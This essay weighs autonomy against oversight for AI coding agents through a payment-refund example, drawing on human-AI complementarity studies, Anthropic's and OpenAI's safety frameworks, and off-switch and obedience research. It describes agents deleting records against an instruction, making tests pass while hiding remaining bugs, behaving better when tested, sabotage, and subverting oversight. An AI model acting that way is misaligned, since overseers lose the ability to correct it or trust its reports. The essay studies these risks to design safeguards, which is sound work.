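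In the 2026 update, combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of the work. This finding is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests the programmer should decide who gets a refund and leave the code to the agent, instead of correcting its code.

### What people catch that AI misses

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested people on tasks closer to supervision. At least three people answered each of 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. The majority answer was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet model.

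People and Sonnet made different mistakes. On 12.7 per cent of the questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong. A perfect referee, who picked the correct answer whenever either had it, would have scored 78 per cent. On the questions held back for testing, such a referee would have scored 78 to 79 per cent choosing between the answers of a human and an AI model, and 75 per cent choosing between those of two AI models. This is a good reason not to replace every human reviewer with a second model. But the researchers chose tasks that AI models found difficult, so the results don't show how often people would catch an agent's mistakes in ordinary work.

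Nobody has a perfect way to choose between human and AI answers. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, mainly based on how confident the human and the AI were. Even with the best rule for each configuration, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better source alone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone in an earlier study of 1,586 questions, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions needed a person.

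In the narrower field of fact-checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. An agent that asks for help only when it is unsure might work well in one kind of task and badly in another, so the shop would need to test this approach on payment repairs before relying on it.

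People who saw an AI's suggestions were less useful as a check on it in a study by Shi and colleagues. The researchers gave some participants the AI's three most likely answers, with reasons, in random order. On questions that the AI got wrong by itself, human accuracy was 20.6 per cent with this help and 36.7 per cent without it. People with the help also recognised fewer unsafe plans (81.2 per cent, compared with 89.7 per cent), though they were better at recognising safe ones. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the difference.

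Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. For the refunds, this suggests showing the programmer the two payment records and asking her whether they are duplicates before showing her the agent's answer.

### Stakes, reach and aims

The colleague's argument starts with how the shop will use a better agent. If it gets jobs where a failure costs far more, the expected loss per job can rise even though the agent fails less often. The bigger jobs may still be worth taking, but they give the shop more reason than before to invest in preventing failures.

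Failures also become harder to see. A programmer can spot a clumsy fix, but an agent that understands the payment system better than she does may make mistakes that only an engineer as good as the agent would notice. Xu and colleagues tried to help people judge difficult questions by splitting the questions into smaller ones and having humans answer those the AI was unsure about. This helped with reading long passages and searching for facts, but not at all with detecting deception. They think the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

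A third problem is that the same mistake can occur in many places at once. When a human programmer misunderstands a refund rule, the damage usually stays in one shop, but thousands of shops may use the same model, and every copy may misunderstand the rule in the same way. A failure that is rare per action can still do a great deal of harm if it happens in all those shops in the same week.

Finally, developers can't yet be sure what aims their models have. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from its models, acknowledges that training is far from perfect and that a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views. The attack on Hugging Face showed how much a skilled agent can do by a route nobody approved. Greater skill makes an agent more useful if its aims are good, but it also increases the harm the agent can do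 if developers are wrong about those aims.

### Safeguards that rise with capability

AI companies already accept that greater capability calls for stronger safeguards, at least against catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds and what developers should do at each. One threshold covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has a moderate capacity to pursue goals by itself and conceal what it is doing. The people deploying the system choose how heavily to rely on it and how much access it gets, so they could bring a model over the threshold by giving it more access.

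At that point, Anthropic thinks developers should make a strong argument that the AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely. It expects that this argument may at first rest mostly on what the AI can't do. As the risk grows, developers will probably need to restrict access, review code, monitor behaviour and show that their models don't tend to deceive people. The best argument for more oversight of capable agents is that people can trust a weak agent partly because it couldn't do much damage if it tried, and they lose that reassurance as it improves.

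Anthropic sets another threshold at AI that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that appears to be doubling the pace of AI progress. It plans to respond with what it calls "eyes on everything", which means logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. The plan does not require a person to approve each action.

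OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar structure. The 2025 version requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as cybersecurity. For models that reach "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. Both companies' frameworks address far worse harms than a mistaken $30 refund, so they don't determine whether a shop's agent should ask before sending one. Anthropic can therefore require stronger safeguards for more capable models and stop asking programmers to approve every command without contradicting itself.

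These are mostly promises companies make about their own models, so outside checks matter. At its threshold for automated research, Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its published risk reports. It also recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the version that introduced these reports, welcomed the extra transparency but pointed out that it still relies largely on self-reporting.

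Anthropic no longer promises to keep the risk from its models acceptably low regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Some of its commitments now depend on its competitors doing the same. The argument is plausible, but it is convenient for a company that profits from carrying on, and any developer could make it. GovAI worries that other companies will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Pacing AI development therefore requires agreement from more than one company, and outsiders who can check that each company keeps its word.

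### Why an agent might let people stop it

Oversight also depends on the agent accepting correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to accept it. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

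Suppose the coding agent has written a script to delete duplicate payment records. If the records really are duplicates, deleting them is worth $100 to the shop. If they aren't, the shop loses $500. The agent is 90 per cent sure that they are. On average, running the script at once is worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $500 = $40. If the agent waits for a programmer who always judges correctly, she will allow the script only when the records are duplicates, so waiting is worth 0.9 × $100 = $90.

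In general, when the person always chooses correctly, the agent's incentive to wait, Δ, is:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

Here U is the value of the action to the person, E is an average and P is a probability. The left-hand quantity is the agent's gain from waiting instead of switching itself off ($90 in the example), and the right-hand quantity is its gain from waiting instead of acting ($50). Neither can be negative, so an agent whose goals match the person's never does worse by letting her decide. It does better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

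The result changes when the programmer makes mistakes. The last column of this table assumes that she makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, whether the script is safe or not.

| How sure the agent is | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect programmer | Waiting for a programmer who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $40 | $90 | $76 |
| 99% | $94 | $99 | $88.60 |

An agent that is 90 per cent sure of what it is supposed to do should still defer to a programmer who makes mistakes, but one that is 99 per cent sure should not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

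This supports giving more capable agents more autonomy, provided that they judge accurately how much they know. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure but, in cases like this one, is right only 90 per cent of the time. It will act at once and gain $40 on average, although waiting would have gained $76. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible.

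The kind of mistake the programmer makes also matters. The game has no penalty for waiting, so if the programmer approves everything, the agent gets the same result as if it had acted at once. If the programmer refuses good actions, waiting is worse than acting. Someone tired of permission prompts is more likely to approve too much than too little, so the agent's waiting mostly slows the shop down and protects it very little.

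Later versions of the game weaken the case for deference when the agent knows more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI has no incentive to defer if it can see everything the person sees. A coding agent that has read the whole codebase comes close to this, but the programmer may know that the shop promised one customer a refund by telephone, which gives the agent a reason to ask her. Simple remedies, such as giving the person more information, can make the AI less inclined to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are fallible, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

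The game assumes that the agent wants what is best for the person, so it can't reassure someone who doubts the agent's aims. Anthropic tries to cover that case in Claude's constitution by asking Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning, because a model with flawed values could be confident and wrong. Anthropic stresses that this isn't blind obedience. Claude needn't do whatever a user says, but it shouldn't resist people with the authority to stop it.

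Some people think this still leaves too much to the model's values. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter reports that several acquaintances prefer to train models simply to follow instructions, which they take to be OpenAI's approach. The acquaintances worry that a model with long-term goals could conclude it must subvert oversight for the greater good. The worry is reasonable, but a model that only follows instructions offers little protection when the instructions are harmful.

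### When obedience costs value

An agent that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such an agent with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. The second agent does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders and the agent has an accurate model of how people choose. It learns the person's preferences from the orders and eventually follows only the good orders.

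The advantage is largest with people who make many mistakes, but it also takes longest to appear with them, because their orders reveal less about what they want. An agent that overrules a careless programmer in its first week is therefore more likely to be wrong than one that has worked with her for a year.

Milli and colleagues then simulated an agent whose model left out some of the things the person cared about. It obeyed too little, and could do worse than an agent that followed every order. Suppose the coding agent has learned that the programmer wants correct totals and a fast database, but doesn't know that accountants need a record of every payment. She tells it to keep the duplicate charges and mark them as refunded. The agent thinks this is a mistake that would clutter the database, so it deletes the charges.

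Including too many possible preferences in the agent's model of a person was safer than including too few. An agent whose model included preferences the person didn't have was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. Developers who are unsure what users care about should therefore include more possible preferences.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a probation period. The agent obeys every order for the first few rounds and checks how often the orders make sense under the preferences it can represent. If too many don't, its model of the person's preferences is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. This works in a simulation where those preferences are fixed and each task is independent of the last. A real programmer changes her mind, and one bad deletion can affect everything that follows. The principle is still sensible because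 it makes an agent's freedom depend on whether it understands the person, not only on how good it is at the job.

### How much trust a record can earn

Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that the priority on human oversight suits the current period of AI development, and that the company aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. This is more reasonable than fixing a level of autonomy forever. The evidence that should count toward that trust depends on how bad the worst mistake could be.

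Suppose the agent has taken 1,000 actions without a disaster. Even if the true chance of a disaster were 3 in 1,000 per action, about one agent in 20 would have a record that clean by luck. If a disaster means a wrong refund of $30, the shop can easily accept that risk. If it means a leak that costs $500,000, the shop would lose an average of $1,500 per action. The agent would need about 300,000 clean actions to show with the same confidence that the chance is below 1 in 100,000.

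An agent's track record, like an autonomy certificate, counts only for the model and conditions in which the agent earned it. A thousand good bug fixes are weak evidence that an agent will handle refunds well. Even a long record could be misleading if the agent behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. A sensible shop would therefore give an agent more freedom one skill at a time, as *The Digital Apprentice* proposes, starting with reversible actions. Zheng and colleagues make a similar distinction between a coding agent that saves changes to a version-controlled project, where people can restore the earlier version, and an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process.

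### Capability, reliability and alignment

When the programmer and her colleague talk about a "better" agent, they may mean one that is more capable, better aligned or more reliable. A more reliable agent does good work more consistently in the shop's own conditions.

| What is in doubt | Example from the payment bug | Useful evidence | What the shop can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent can't work out why customers pay twice | Tests on difficult repairs | Help it or give the job to a person |
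| Reliability | The agent fixes the bug on Monday and breaks the same code on Thursday | A long record in the shop's own systems | Check samples and keep mistakes easy to undo |
| Alignment | The agent makes the tests pass and hides the fact that some customers still pay twice | Tests and monitoring, though good behaviour in tests may not carry over | Put limits and logs where the agent can't change them |

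Capability tests are most informative about the first row. They are somewhat informative about the second, since a stronger model usually makes fewer mistakes, but a benchmark score doesn't show how often an agent will fail in an unfamiliar system. They provide almost no information about the third, because an agent that fixes 99 bugs out of 100 could still hide the remaining one.

People who want more autonomy usually point to average performance, where human corrections can do more harm than good. People who want more oversight usually worry about rare disasters and bad intentions, which hardly affect an average. These arguments often don't address each other, and both can be right about the same agent. The evidence on human-AI combinations is a strong reason for a programmer not to second-guess every line of code, but it doesn't justify giving the agent access to every customer's records.

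They also mean different things by oversight. One side means approving each action, and the other means limits, monitoring and audits. At the higher levels of autonomy that Zheng and colleagues describe, nobody supervises the individual steps, so failures come more often from badly chosen goals and limits than from mistakes in carrying them out. People therefore need to put more effort into designing those goals and limits before the agent starts, because removing approvals without that work reduces oversight.

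### Fewer prompts and more oversight

The shop relied on manual approval for its old agent. The programmer answered 40 prompts for each repair and spent about six seconds on each. With the new agent, the shop could use those four minutes differently.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the programmer | 40 commands, six seconds each | 2 questions, two minutes each |
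| What she decides | Whether each command may run | What counts as a duplicate charge, and whether the fix goes live |
| Automated review | None | A separate model checks every command |
| Customer records | The agent works on the live database | The agent works on a copy |
| Refunds | Sent as soon as she approves the command | Held for a day; no more than $50 each or $2,000 a day in total |
| Afterwards | Nobody looks again | The software logs every action, and an employee checks 100 refunds a month, picked at random |

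The programmer gets 38 fewer prompts, and the agent has more autonomy because it does almost all of the work without her. It is also under more oversight, because the new arrangement protects the shop even when she isn't paying close attention. The old one depended on her noticing one dangerous command among 40, and Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that she usually wouldn't.

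The monthly sample tests the agent's reliability. If the agent sends 1,000 refunds a month and ten are wrong, a random check of 100 has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. The daily limit caps refund losses at $2,000 a day, even if the agent has bad aims, but only if the payment system enforces it. An agent that doesn't follow its instructions could ignore a limit written there.

The arrangement has drawbacks. Customers wait a day for their money, somebody has to build the copy of the database, and an employee has to read the sample properly. The model that reviews commands may miss the same problems the agent misses. The shop can recover a wrong refund after an audit, but it can't undo a password leak, so it should keep secrets out of the agent's reach.

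After several months of clean samples, the shop could raise the refund limit to $100 or stop holding small refunds for a day. If it installs a new model, it could return to the original limits until that model has its own record. It would have little reason to go back to 40 prompts.
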